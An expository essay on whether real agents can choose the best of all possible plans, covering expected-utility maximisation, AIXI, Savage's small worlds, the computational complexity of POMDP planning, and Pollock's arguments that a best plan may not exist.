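# Choosing the best of all possible plans: why real agents do not and cannot work that way

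## What does it mean for an agent to choose the best of all plans?

In decision theory, economics and the theory of artificial intelligence, the standard picture of an ideal agent is a maximiser. Such an agent scores each of its options by how good it would be and takes the one with the highest score. When the options are whole courses of action, the agent scores every possible plan and carries out the best one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 how to score gambles with known odds. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the scoring in 1954 to cases where the odds are a matter of personal judgement. From 2000 onwards, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added a theory of learning to define a fully specified agent called AIXI.

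No human being decides by comparing all possible plans, and Savage thought it absurd to try. The idea persists partly because it is exact and partly because it rests on an appealing intuition. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, 2022) states that intuition clearly, then attacks it. If you are comparing a handful of plans and could check one more with no extra effort, there seems to be no reason to refuse, since you can ignore the extra plan if it turns out worse.

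Critics raise several largely unrelated objections to the idea that an agent chooses the best of all plans. Searching takes time and memory. There may be no best plan to find. Deciding how long to deliberate is itself a decision. The scores may be wrong, in which case searching for the highest score will tend to select plans that were mistakenly scored too high. And a real agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. Whether any of these objections succeeds depends on what someone means by calling an agent a maximiser, so the definitions come first.

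### Two lakes and two days

Suppose an angler has two days to fish and wants to catch as many fish as possible. Each day she goes to either the north lake or the south lake and catches one fish or none. At the north lake, she has a 50 per cent chance of catching a fish each day, whatever happened the day before. The south lake is either full, so she would catch a fish on every visit, or barren, so she would never catch one. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is full.

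An *action* is what the agent does at one step, here going north or south. An *observation* is what the agent sees as a result, here fish or no fish. The *history* is the record of actions and observations so far, and the *horizon* is the number of future steps the agent considers, here two. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance. The angler has four plans: north twice, south twice, or one of each in either order. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history, such as "Start south; go back south after a fish, otherwise go north." She has two options for the first day, two for the second day if she caught something and two if she did not, so there are eight policies. Four of these ignore the first day's result, so they are equivalent to the four plans.

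To rank the eight, she needs a *criterion*, a function that gives each plan or outcome a number. Hers counts fish. A criterion that scores outcomes, as hers does, is called a *utility function*. She does not know which outcome will follow, so she scores a policy by its *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the histories that might result, each multiplied by its probability.

| First day | Second day, after a fish | Second day, after no fish | Expected fish |
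|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | North | 1.00 |
| North | North | South | 0.95 |
| North | South | North | 0.95 |
| North | South | South | 0.90 |
| South | South | South | 0.80 |
| South | South | North | **1.10** |
| South | North | South | 0.60 |
| South | North | North | 0.90 |

The *maximum* of the last column is 1.10. The *argmax* is the option, or set of options, with that value. Here it is a policy: start south, stay if it works, and leave if it does not. The best fixed plan, north twice, has a value of only 1.00. South is the worse lake on any single day, but visiting it shows whether it is full, and the agent can use that information only if it follows a policy. So "all plans" has to mean "all policies" wherever an agent can react to what it sees.

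There is a second way to reach the same answer, and it starts from the end. Suppose the angler has gone south and caught a fish. The lake is full, so going south again is worth 1 and going north 0.5; she would take the 1. Suppose she went south and caught nothing. South is now worth 0 and north 0.5, so she would take the 0.5. If she spent the first day in the north she has learned nothing about the south, and the better choice for the second day is north again, at 0.5. Now step back to the first morning:

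- South: 0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.10
- North: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.00

She works backwards, alternately taking the maximum over her own choices and the average over possible outcomes, a procedure computer scientists call *expectimax*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) states as a theorem that expectimax always gives the same actions as comparing whole policies at the start. So an agent that decides one move at a time still fits the model if it picks each move by expectimax out to the horizon.

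The length of the horizon strongly affects how an agent behaves. Hutter's example is an agent that earns a reward only when it wins a game of chess. With a horizon of one move it would play very badly, since almost no single move brings a reward. Many theorists use an infinite horizon and shrink rewards by a constant factor with each step. For that case, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an effective horizon, the point after which all remaining rewards can change the total by no more than a chosen amount. If each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before, the rewards after the first 44 steps make up at most one per cent of the largest possible total.

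### The formula and what it takes for granted

In symbols the model is one line:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, u(h)$$

Here Π is the set of all available policies, *h* is a complete history out to the horizon, *P*(*h* | π) is the probability of that history if the agent follows policy π, and *u* is the criterion. An agent that computes the sum for every policy in Π and then executes the one with the highest sum is an *all-plans maximiser*, and the part that scores the policies is its *evaluator*. The formula is short because it relies heavily on four assumptions.

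One requirement is that Π contain everything the agent could do. The table above meets it only because the story rules out staying at home or asking a neighbour about the south lake. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972), Savage's reply to anyone who found an option missing was to add it to the list. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Someone may object that breaking the sixth egg into the bowl could spoil the omelet and force a further decision about breakfast. Savage answers that the act was too coarse and should be replaced by several more specific ones, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is spoiled.

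Choosing the best plan also assumes exact evaluation. The angler's 0.4 is given, and so is the fact that she cares only about fish. Savage's method of enlarging the description partly helps here too. A cook who is unsure whether one bad egg ruins a six-egg omelet can treat the answer as another unknown feature of the world, with its own probability. This accounts for his ignorance about eggs, but it doesn't correct careless probabilities or numbers for the outcomes that fail to match what matters to him.

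Choosing the best of all plans also assumes that computation takes no time or effort. The angler does the calculation instantly, though a third day would raise the number of policies from eight to 128. The same assumption applies to logic, so an all-plans maximiser already believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Savage remarks that anyone who believed the axioms of mathematics and everything that follows from them could recite the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand and would have no use for studying mathematics.

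The last assumption is that the agent is separate from its world. The south lake is full or barren regardless of how the angler deliberates, and nothing in either lake can change her rule for choosing. In *Embedded Agents*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in any of them. They call agents like Alexei *dualistic*. An *embedded* agent is a physical part of the world it acts on.

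### AIXI

The angler already knows there are two lakes, and she knows the odds for one and the two possibilities for the other. Hutter asked what an ideal agent should do without such knowledge, and his answer was AIXI. AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in cycles, taking an action and receiving an observation and a reward in each one. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

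AIXI begins with every environment that a computer program could generate. Each program *q* gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a ten-bit program starts at 1/1024, and each extra bit halves the weight. The scheme, from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, follows two old pieces of advice, to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and to favour the simple ones. As the history grows, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced a different one. The angler does the same with just two hypotheses about the south lake, weighted 0.4 and 0.6, and catching a single fish there eliminates one of them.

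Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the current cycle, and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life. *U* is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q*. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each complete possible future, the last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly that future, together with the past AIXI has already seen, in response to AIXI's actions. This sum serves as the future's probability. The square bracket is the reward that the future would bring. The alternating maxima and sums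 are expectimax again. Working back from the last cycle to the current one, they average over what the environment might send back and choose the best action at each step.

Kim and Lee put it more compactly by saying that AIXI is the optimal policy for a single environment that blends all the environments by their weights. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but other agents can do better than AIXI in particular environments. The same is true of the angler. Her best policy is worth 1.10 on average, but if the south lake is barren, she will average half a fish over the two days, while a neighbour who always goes north will average one.

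*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to other utility functions, so the criterion for the best plan can be a function of the whole history. The horizon is the main choice left open, and the universal machine is a minor one. AIXI takes all four assumptions as far as they will go. It is also uncomputable, and because it considers only computable worlds, none of them contains AIXI.

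### Four things people mean by it

Writers who defend or attack the idea of an agent that chooses the best of all plans often have different claims in mind, and they cause a lot of confusion when they switch from one claim to another without saying so.

The most modest meaning is a mathematical definition. For the two lakes, the policy worth 1.10 is the best one, even if nobody ever works it out. Hutter's 2003 paper proposes AIXI as a definition of the problem of artificial intelligence, and his 2012 survey calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

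A much stronger claim is that some agent runs the formula as a procedure: it generates the policies, scores them and picks the one with the highest score. Turner and Baker describe such a procedure, "brute-force plan search", in which the agent considers all possible action sequences, models the effects of each and takes the one with the highest evaluation. It is easy to slip from the definition to the procedure. Hutter denies that AIXI is really an algorithm, but a page later he describes how it plans "algorithmically", by a deep tree search through its entire life.

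People also use the model as a standard for judging choices made in some other way. By that standard, the neighbour who always goes north loses a tenth of a fish in expectation, whatever the reason for his habit. Hutter calls AIXI a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at, and Genewein and colleagues describe a measure of intelligence on which AIXI is the upper bound by construction. Savage wanted to use his axioms "to police my own decisions for consistency". Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that consistency is a limited kind of rationality, because it doesn't require accurate probabilities. A gambler who bets on roulette because he feels lucky can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so on this view satisfying them doesn't show that a person's choices are good.

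Finally, the model can serve as a prediction that people, animals or machines will choose as the formula would. Savage allowed this reading of his axioms but thought less of it, calling it "a crude and shallow empirical theory" that is useful in limited domains. The prediction can hold even for agents who never follow the procedure. An angler who grew up with the maxim "try the new place first, and go back if it was good" does what the table recommends without having seen a table. Economists therefore say that a person whose choices satisfy the axioms chooses "as though" maximising expected utility, which leaves open what goes on in the person's head.

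One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Turner and Baker, for instance, do not dispute the definition, but they object to building agents that carry out the procedure and to treating argmax as a reasonable idealisation or limit of real agents.

### Savage's two proverbs

Savage saw the gap between the standard and the procedure very early and described it with two proverbs. He associated treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision with "look before you leap", and contrasted this with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it".

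Taken to its extreme, the advice to look first requires a person to envisage every conceivable policy for the rest of their life, in minute detail, and choose one here and now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is nothing like anything people can do, not because they might later regret their choice. He added that planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way is also beyond us, even when we narrow the possibilities as far as we reasonably can.

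Savage built his theory on the principle of choosing among complete plans in advance, even though he recognised that people could not follow it in full. He argued that people who make decisions as they arise still plan ahead, but within a much smaller world. They isolate a manageable part of the larger problem and treat it as if it were everything.

Savage defined a *state* of the world as a description that leaves out nothing relevant, and a smaller world as one that neglects some distinctions between states. For example, a dozen eggs, one of them brown and each either good or rotten, make a world with 4,096 states. Somebody who cares only about the brown egg can work with two, and "the brown egg is rotten" then stands for 2,048 states of the larger world. Outcomes become coarser in the same way. Savage's Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars,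 and the simplest analysis treats these as three certain enjoyments. But the convertible is fragile and will be worth buying only if he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, illness in the family could make any car a mistake, and inflation could make either car a bargain. A sure outcome in the small world is therefore a gamble in the large one. This does no harm if the probabilities and utilities in the small world agree with those the person would have reached in the large one, and Savage called such a small world a *microcosm*.

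Later writers tend to define small worlds by what a person can manage. For Binmore, a small world is one in which the decision-maker can consider every possibility in advance, including what she would come to believe after each piece of news she might receive. In a large world she cannot, sometimes because there are too many possibilities and sometimes because nobody has thought of them yet. No one, Binmore says, would blame Newton for failing to explore the idea that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add. Binmore counts a game such as chess as a small world almost by definition, since the rules fix every position and move. Savage, however, gives chess as an example of what we cannot manage. Both have a point, because the list of possibilities in chess is complete but far too long to go through.

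Savage's son Sam, who also works on decisions under uncertainty, defends small-world models in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) by comparing them to paper aeroplanes. A paper aeroplane leaves out nearly everything about an airliner, but it flies, and someone who wants to build an airliner learns more from it than from a plastic replica that cannot fly. Leonard Savage would probably have agreed, but he could find no general rule for deciding which small world to cut out of the large one. He thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience, which leaves the first step of every real decision outside the theory.

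## Can every plan be compared with finite computation?

The angler with two days to fish had eight policies to choose from, and a third day would give her 128. For any agent with two actions and two possible observations at each step, the number of policies at horizon *T* is

$$2^{\,2^{T}-1}$$

The exponent is the number of situations the agent could face. There is one before the first day, two before the second (fish or no fish), and four before the third, for a total of 2^*T* − 1 over *T* days. The agent can pick either action in each situation, regardless of what it picks in the others, so each situation doubles the number of policies. With ten days there are 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308.

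That number proves little by itself against the all-plans maximiser, because nobody has to go through the policies one by one. The angler can work backwards from the last day and settle each situation separately, since what she would do after one history has no effect on what she should do after another. If she keeps an entry for every history, her own actions included, a ten-day problem has 4^10 complete histories, or about a million. A laptop gets through them in moments and finds exactly the policy that would have come top of the list of 10^308.

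Over a hundred days there are about 10^60 histories, and a machine that handled a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^24 times the present age of the universe. But this number can also mislead, because all that matters to the angler each morning is whether she has tried the south lake and, if so, what she found there. That leaves at most three states of knowledge to consider each day. With fewer than three hundred small calculations, she can find that it is best to start in the south, for an expected 69.7 fish against 50 for always going north. The work needed to find the best policy depends on how far a problem allows histories to be merged like this, and you can't tell that from either count.

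### Three hundred greasy blocks

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock describes a problem that people find easy but that the planning programs he knew of could not solve. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, and a panel has a numbered button for each. Pushing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to lift the matching block off the table. Each block removed earns 100 dollars. Every block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always lifts a dry block, but it lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. The player has 300 chances to push a button or do nothing. Between chances, she may pay a dollar to look at the table and see which blocks are left, but she can't tell which are greasy.

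Everyone Pollock tried this on quickly came up with the best plan, which is to push each button once and not bother to look. A first push has a 55 percent chance of removing its block, so it is worth $55 less the $2 it costs, or $53 a block and $15,900 for all 300. When Pollock surveyed the existing decision-theoretic planners, none could solve the problem and most could not even encode it. Each block is on the table or off it, and greasy or dry, which gives 2^600 states of the world, about 10^180. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10^78 elementary particles in the universe and puts the difference at 52 orders of magnitude, though his own figures give 102.

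People can be right so quickly because the plan can be proved best in a few steps, without examining any other plan. A block that has survived a push must be greasy, so another push on it is worth at most $8. A push on an untouched block is worth $53, and no push is ever worth more. The player has only 300 pushes, and the plan gets the full $53 from every one.

Pollock's own explanation is that we need to consider only the states our chosen plan might get us into. He concludes that real agents cannot find what he calls universal plans, which prescribe an action for every situation in the rest of an agent's existence. (He also argues, as a separate objection, that there is usually no best plan to find.) The example supports only the weaker conclusion that an agent cannot write its policy as a table with one line for each of the 2^600 states. "Push each button once" is a complete four-word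 policy for the same problem. Pollock allows that a well-behaved world might permit such general descriptions, but he thinks it preposterous that they could cover everything a real agent may meet. He may well be right, but the large number of states doesn't establish this.

### The worst cases

Firmer results come from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Both the lakes and the blocks are *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. In a POMDP, the world is always in one of a number of states, which the agent may not be able to see. Each action brings a reward and moves the world to a new state with some probability. The agent then gets an observation, which may reveal a lot about the new state or nothing. Planning means finding the best policy for an agent that knows all these probabilities and rewards in advance, so none of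 the difficulty comes from not knowing them.

Theorists count a method as fast, or *polynomial-time*, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class P contains the problems that have such methods. The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that stays within the same kind of limit, however long it takes. Planning over a finite horizon is in PSPACE because a computer can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time and reuse the memory. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) recounts that Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that every other problem in the class can be recast as a planning problem, so a fast planner would solve them all quickly.

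The translation works roughly by turning a long logical formula into a planning problem. The formula is made of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of its few yes-or-no variables has the required value. One clause is picked at random, and the agent isn't told which. The variables are then set in order, some by the agent and the others at random in full view of the agent. At the end, the agent receives a penalty if the hidden clause is not satisfied. The agent can be certain of avoiding the penalty only if it has a policy for responding to the random values that always satisfies every clause. Such a policy exists exactly when the expected penalty under the best policy is zero, and deciding whether one exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

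This applies to any method of finding the best policy, even one that doesn't compare plans. A habit or instinct that quickly produced the best policy in every POMDP could also be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

Settling for a nearly best policy does not help in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible value in every POMDP, unless P equals PSPACE. Part of the reason is that a method with such a guarantee would also determine whether any policy has a value above zero, because a policy worth zero does not achieve any fixed fraction of a positive value. Lusena and colleagues note that existing methods are both fast and close to the best in many cases. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers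 every case.

With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value. Discounting makes this less serious, because an agent can stop at its effective horizon and accept a small error. But the angler has two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, so even an effective horizon of 44 steps gives about 3 × 10^26 histories.

Planning is harder for several agents who share a goal but not their observations than for a single agent. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots pushing a box, where stopping to communicate takes time. Working backwards no longer lets each choice be made separately, because what one robot should do depends on what the other would do after observations the first cannot see. To prove how hard this is,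 Bernstein and colleagues imagine two agents who each learn the position of one square in a huge grid and must each name a tile for it. The agents avoid a penalty only if their tiles could belong to one consistent tiling. To avoid it for every pair of squares, they must agree on a tiling of the whole grid beforehand. Forty steps are enough to pick out two squares from a grid of about a million. Such problems are complete for NEXP, a class for which even checking a proposed answer can take exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues expect them to require doubly exponential time in the worst case, which is how the number of policies grows, so here the policy count may be a fair guide to the work.

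| Planning problem | Difficulty | Is a polynomial-time method impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| State visible, every state listed | In P | No, one exists |
| No observations, finite horizon | NP-complete | Only if P ≠ NP |
| Partial observations, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| State visible, states described by features | EXP-complete | Yes, proved |
| Several agents with separate observations, finite horizon | NEXP-complete | Yes, proved |
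| Partial observations, infinite horizon | Undecidable | Yes, and so is any slower method |

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and EXP contains those solvable in exponential time. Theorists know that P differs from EXP and NEXP, so those two rows are secure. They have not proved that P differs from NP or from PSPACE, although nearly all of them believe it. Whether P equals NP was still open at the end of November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) proves that some problems solvable with memory proportional to their size need nearly quadratic time, but separating P from PSPACE would require proving that some problem in PSPACE needs more time than any fixed power of its size. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released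 a proof in November 2026 of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. If P turned out to equal PSPACE, the case against exact planning over a finite horizon would lose its main theoretical support.

### AIXI with a time limit

AIXI has to plan without knowing the rules, and no finite amount of time is enough to compute its formula, because each probability in it depends on which programs would produce a certain output. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will.

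For some uncomputable quantities, called *limit computable*, a program can put out a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI's actions are not limit computable, at least for an infinite horizon and with Hutter's original definition of value. Hutter had written in 2003 that they could be reached in this way, though extremely slowly. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good. Increasingly accurate estimates of their values may then keep switching order forever, and no finite amount of checking can show that the values are equal.

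Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal that is not even limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research. They therefore change the definition of value and let the agent take any action within a small margin of the best. With these changes, the agent no longer has to resolve near-ties and is limit computable, but it still cannot tell when its current guess has become good enough.

Hutter had also proposed an agent that finishes its calculations. AIXI*tl* has a limit *l* on the length of the programs it considers and a limit *t* on how long each may run per cycle. It doesn't search through plans. It compares programs, each of which outputs an action together with an estimate of the reward that would follow:

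1. Before it starts, AIXI*tl* generates every string of symbols up to a set length and keeps the ones that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its reward, as measured by AIXI's own standard.
2. It discards any program longer than *l*.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps and takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* always acts on an estimate at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Its running time is about 2^*l* × *t* per cycle. If *l* is 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-character text message, that means running up to 10^301 programs for every action. The preparation takes even longer, because its running time doubles with every extra bit of proof, and the proofs are typically much longer than the programs. Hutter calls the factor 2^*l* "unreasonably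 large" and thinks a direct implementation is possible only in toy environments, if at all. He also points out that a program may act well without being able to show quickly that it does, and that one program may start a strategy that a different program then has to finish.

So finite computation is enough for a version of AIXI, but only in the sense that it is enough to crack a code by trying every key. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA. AIXI would have little trouble reading it, because the public key already determines the answer and the theory measures only how much AIXI has to learn, ignoring how much it has to compute. RSA is safe against real computers because they can't feasibly do that computation.

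### Easier problems

Worst-case theorems don't rule out large families of easy problems, and researchers have found several. In the most familiar ones, the agent always sees the state of the world. The past then makes no difference to what it should do next, and working backwards needs only one table entry for each state and time step. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, put the running time at about *K*^4 when the numbers of states and actions and the horizon are all at most *K*. When *K* is 1,000, that is about a trillion steps, which a modern computer can handle without much difficulty.

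The difficulty is the number of states, which doubles with each yes-or-no feature added. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot that fetches coffee and mail and tidies a laboratory. Its world has five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no features, such as whether mail is waiting, which makes 400 states. Ten more yes-or-no features would make 409,600. When the input is a short list of features and rules instead of a table of all the states, planning is hard even if the agent always knows the current state. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, report that this problem is EXP-complete in general and PSPACE-complete when the number of actions stays polynomial in the length of the description.

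Boutilier and colleagues reply that planners can also use the features that cause the explosion to find ways around it. A planner can ignore features that make no difference to the task, treat similar states as one, or divide a problem into parts. The greasy blocks are an extreme case because they amount to 300 copies of one tiny problem, linked only by a limit on the number of pushes.

For agents that cannot see the state, Golowich and colleagues assume that the problem is *observable*, meaning that different beliefs about the hidden state always lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random one otherwise meets this condition. With such a sensor, the effect of any early mistake about the state gradually fades, so a planner can use a short window of recent actions and observations and ignore the rest. It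 can then find a nearly optimal policy in *quasipolynomial* time, meaning that the running time is the size of the problem raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of that size.

Dobson and colleagues weakened the assumption in November 2026. They call a problem *decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state is. If that probability is a half, the chance that twenty guesses in a row are all wrong is about one in a million, so the agent almost certainly guessed right at least once in the last twenty steps. It doesn't know when, but it can track how likely it is to have been right at each step, and they show that this summary is enough to plan with. Every observable problem is decodable, and it is much easier to check whether a problem is decodable than how observable it is. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested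 the main proof strategy for a related case, which Dobson and colleagues then generalised and simplified.

Both results are about policies that are nearly the best. Requiring the exact maximum brings the old difficulty back, as Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. Exact planning is still PSPACE-hard in worlds that reveal their true state half the time and otherwise give only the usual hints. There is always a tiny chance that the state is never revealed, and the exactly best policy must handle that case perfectly too. A planner that accepts a small loss can ignore it. Much of the computation in exact maximisation for such problems therefore goes into preparing for events that will almost never happen.

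Quasipolynomial time can also be impractical. For a problem of size 1,000, a method that runs in *n* to the power log *n* (with logarithms to base two) takes about 10^30 steps. That is far fewer than the 10^301 steps of an exponential method, but still too many for any practical computer, and the real bounds have further constants in the exponent. Golowich and colleagues gave reasons to think that no polynomial-time method exists, but they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logical problems always take exponential time. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had disproved the conjecture, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Without the conjecture, it is an open question whether observable or decodable problems can be solved much faster.

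### Is the world one of the easy cases?

Golowich and colleagues point out that we can often improve our sensors but usually cannot alter how the world changes, so it makes sense to look for assumptions about observation. Such an assumption may well hold in a factory or a warehouse, but it is much less likely to hold for an agent that acts in the world at large. Observability requires at least as many possible observations as there are states. Decodability relaxes this requirement but increases the running time. If an agent can receive a thousand different observations in a world of a million states, no guessing rule can guarantee more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right in every state, and the exponent in the running time grows a thousandfold. These theorems are therefore of almost no use to an agent whose senses take in a small part of its surroundings.

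The greasy blocks also fail the test. An agent looking at the table sees one of 2^300 arrangements, but the world has 2^600 states, so the agent's guaranteed chance of guessing the state is at most about one in 10^90. The problem is still easy, for a reason unrelated to sensors. The known tractable classes therefore do not mark the limit of what agents can plan, and nobody has a general test for where that limit lies.

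In practice, people usually supply the structure themselves. Boutilier and colleagues note that a professional decision analyst often builds a model by hand and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. The model is one of Savage's small worlds, and the computer finds the best plan within it. Pollock thinks this is fine for a robot that delivers mail but hopeless for a rover exploring a strange planet, where something outside the model, such as loose sand of a certain colour, may turn out to matter most. For the rover, he says, "the only planning domain is the whole world". No theorem proves that the whole world is a worst case, but none of the fast methods applies to it as it stands. An agent that uses one of them has already left things out without comparing all the alternatives.

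## Is there always a best plan to find?

Even an agent with unlimited computing power could find a best plan only if one existed. Any finite list of plans has a highest scorer, or several that tie. Pollock argues that outside narrow, artificial problems, an agent's plans don't form a finite list, and that almost any plan it might adopt has a better rival. This is his main objection to choosing the best plan, and the size of the search is a secondary one.

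### Gold and silver

The argument begins with why plans should be judged at all. Classical decision theory, as Pollock reads it, compares single actions. He imagines an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Both loads would fit at once, but the weight might damage the springs. Each delivery is worth $1,000, each trip costs $100, and carrying both loads together adds an average of $400 in damage to the springs.

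| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take the gold alone | $900 |
| Take the silver alone | $900 |
| Take both on one trip | $1,500 |
| Make two trips, one for each | $1,800 |

The best single trip carries both loads, but a driver with time for two trips should make two. Taking the gold alone makes sense only as one of those two trips.

One action can also interfere with another. A delivery robot with a low battery may do best to recharge before it delivers a package. But if it picks a cheap charging station across town, where other jobs will keep it busy all afternoon, it may do better to deliver first. Pollock concludes that agents must choose among plans, which are groups of actions considered as units. He expects people who work on planning to answer, "Of course. So what?", since few of them would disagree.

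### A robot that could always do more

Pollock uses the term *local plan* for a plan that has a limited purpose and need not cover everything the agent will do. He thinks real agents have to work with local plans because their knowledge and goals keep changing. A planetary rover that sees a sandstorm coming acquires the goal of finding shelter, and it can't rework everything it has ever planned for each new goal. If agents had to do that, Pollock says, he would have to replan his entire life to plan a sandwich for lunch.

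An agent has to choose between two local plans when they compete. Pollock counts two plans as competitors if carrying out both would be worth less than carrying out one of them alone. In his example, an office robot is told to copy a document and take the copy to either of two offices. It could visit both, but the second visit would take effort and achieve nothing. The obvious rule is to adopt a plan only if no competitor has a higher expected value.

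Suppose that delivering to office 1 is worth 10, delivering to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Office 1 is worth more than office 2, but "office 2, then recharge" is worth 13 and still competes with "office 1", so the rule forbids "office 1". It also forbids "office 2, then recharge", because "office 1, then recharge" is worth 15. If the robot could also water the plants, for another 3, the rule would forbid that plan too, because going to office 2, recharging and watering the plants would be worth 16. As long as there is always something else worth doing, every local plan has a better competitor, so the rule forbids them all.

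One remedy is to compare the two offices with everything else held fixed. Office 1 wins by 15 to 13 if both plans include recharging, and by 10 to 8 if neither does. A stricter remedy would be to exclude recharging because it has nothing to do with the delivery. Pollock has a good argument against banning plans that combine unrelated goals. The two-trip plan for the truck also combines them, so a ban would send the driver back to overloading her springs.

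Local plans therefore should not be compared by their total value, since part of that value only reflects how much each plan covers. The robot's day as a whole may still have a best arrangement.

### Plans for the rest of a life

Pollock considers avoiding this problem by comparing only *universal plans*, which cover the rest of an agent's existence. Nobody can add another errand to such a plan, and no agent can carry out two different ones. Universal plans are policies whose horizon is the end of the agent's life, so the battery example doesn't apply to them.

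He answers that no real agent could form one, since even an agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no properties of its surroundings would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90. As with the greasy blocks, the number alone doesn't settle the matter. More importantly, the objection is now about computation and no longer gives any reason to think that there is no best plan.

A defender of the model can say that an ideal agent would find the best plan, and that failing to find it is a flaw in real agents, not in the model. Pollock (2003) responds in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* that a theory of rationality is supposed to tell real agents how to decide, so it cannot require something they are unable to do. This is a strong objection to using the model as a procedure, but a much weaker one to using it only to define the best plan or to measure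 how far a choice falls short of it.

But an unreachable plan can mislead us even as a standard. Adam Morton (2005), in a review of Paul Weirich's *Realistic Decision Theory*, points out that if we follow a theory of ideal rationality, we may take steps that turn out badly because the steps that should come next are too hard for us. For example, a chess player who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice but can't find the moves that justify it loses a piece for nothing.

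### Wine that keeps improving

Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, argues that universal plans may not have well-defined values, even for an agent without limits, because any planning horizon is arbitrary. However far ahead the agent looks, there is some chance that it will still be alive and pursuing goals beyond that point, and those goals might be valuable enough to change which plan is best.

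An older puzzle of his, quoted from a 1983 paper in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), makes the role of the horizon easier to see. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when to drink it.

Suppose the owner of a bottle of wine is immortal and perfectly patient, and the wine is worth *n* if she opens it after *n* years. Whatever year she picks, the next would have been better, and if she never opens the bottle she gets nothing. The set of best plans (the argmax) is therefore empty, so an agent that must choose the best of all plans could compare every date and still have no plan to carry out.

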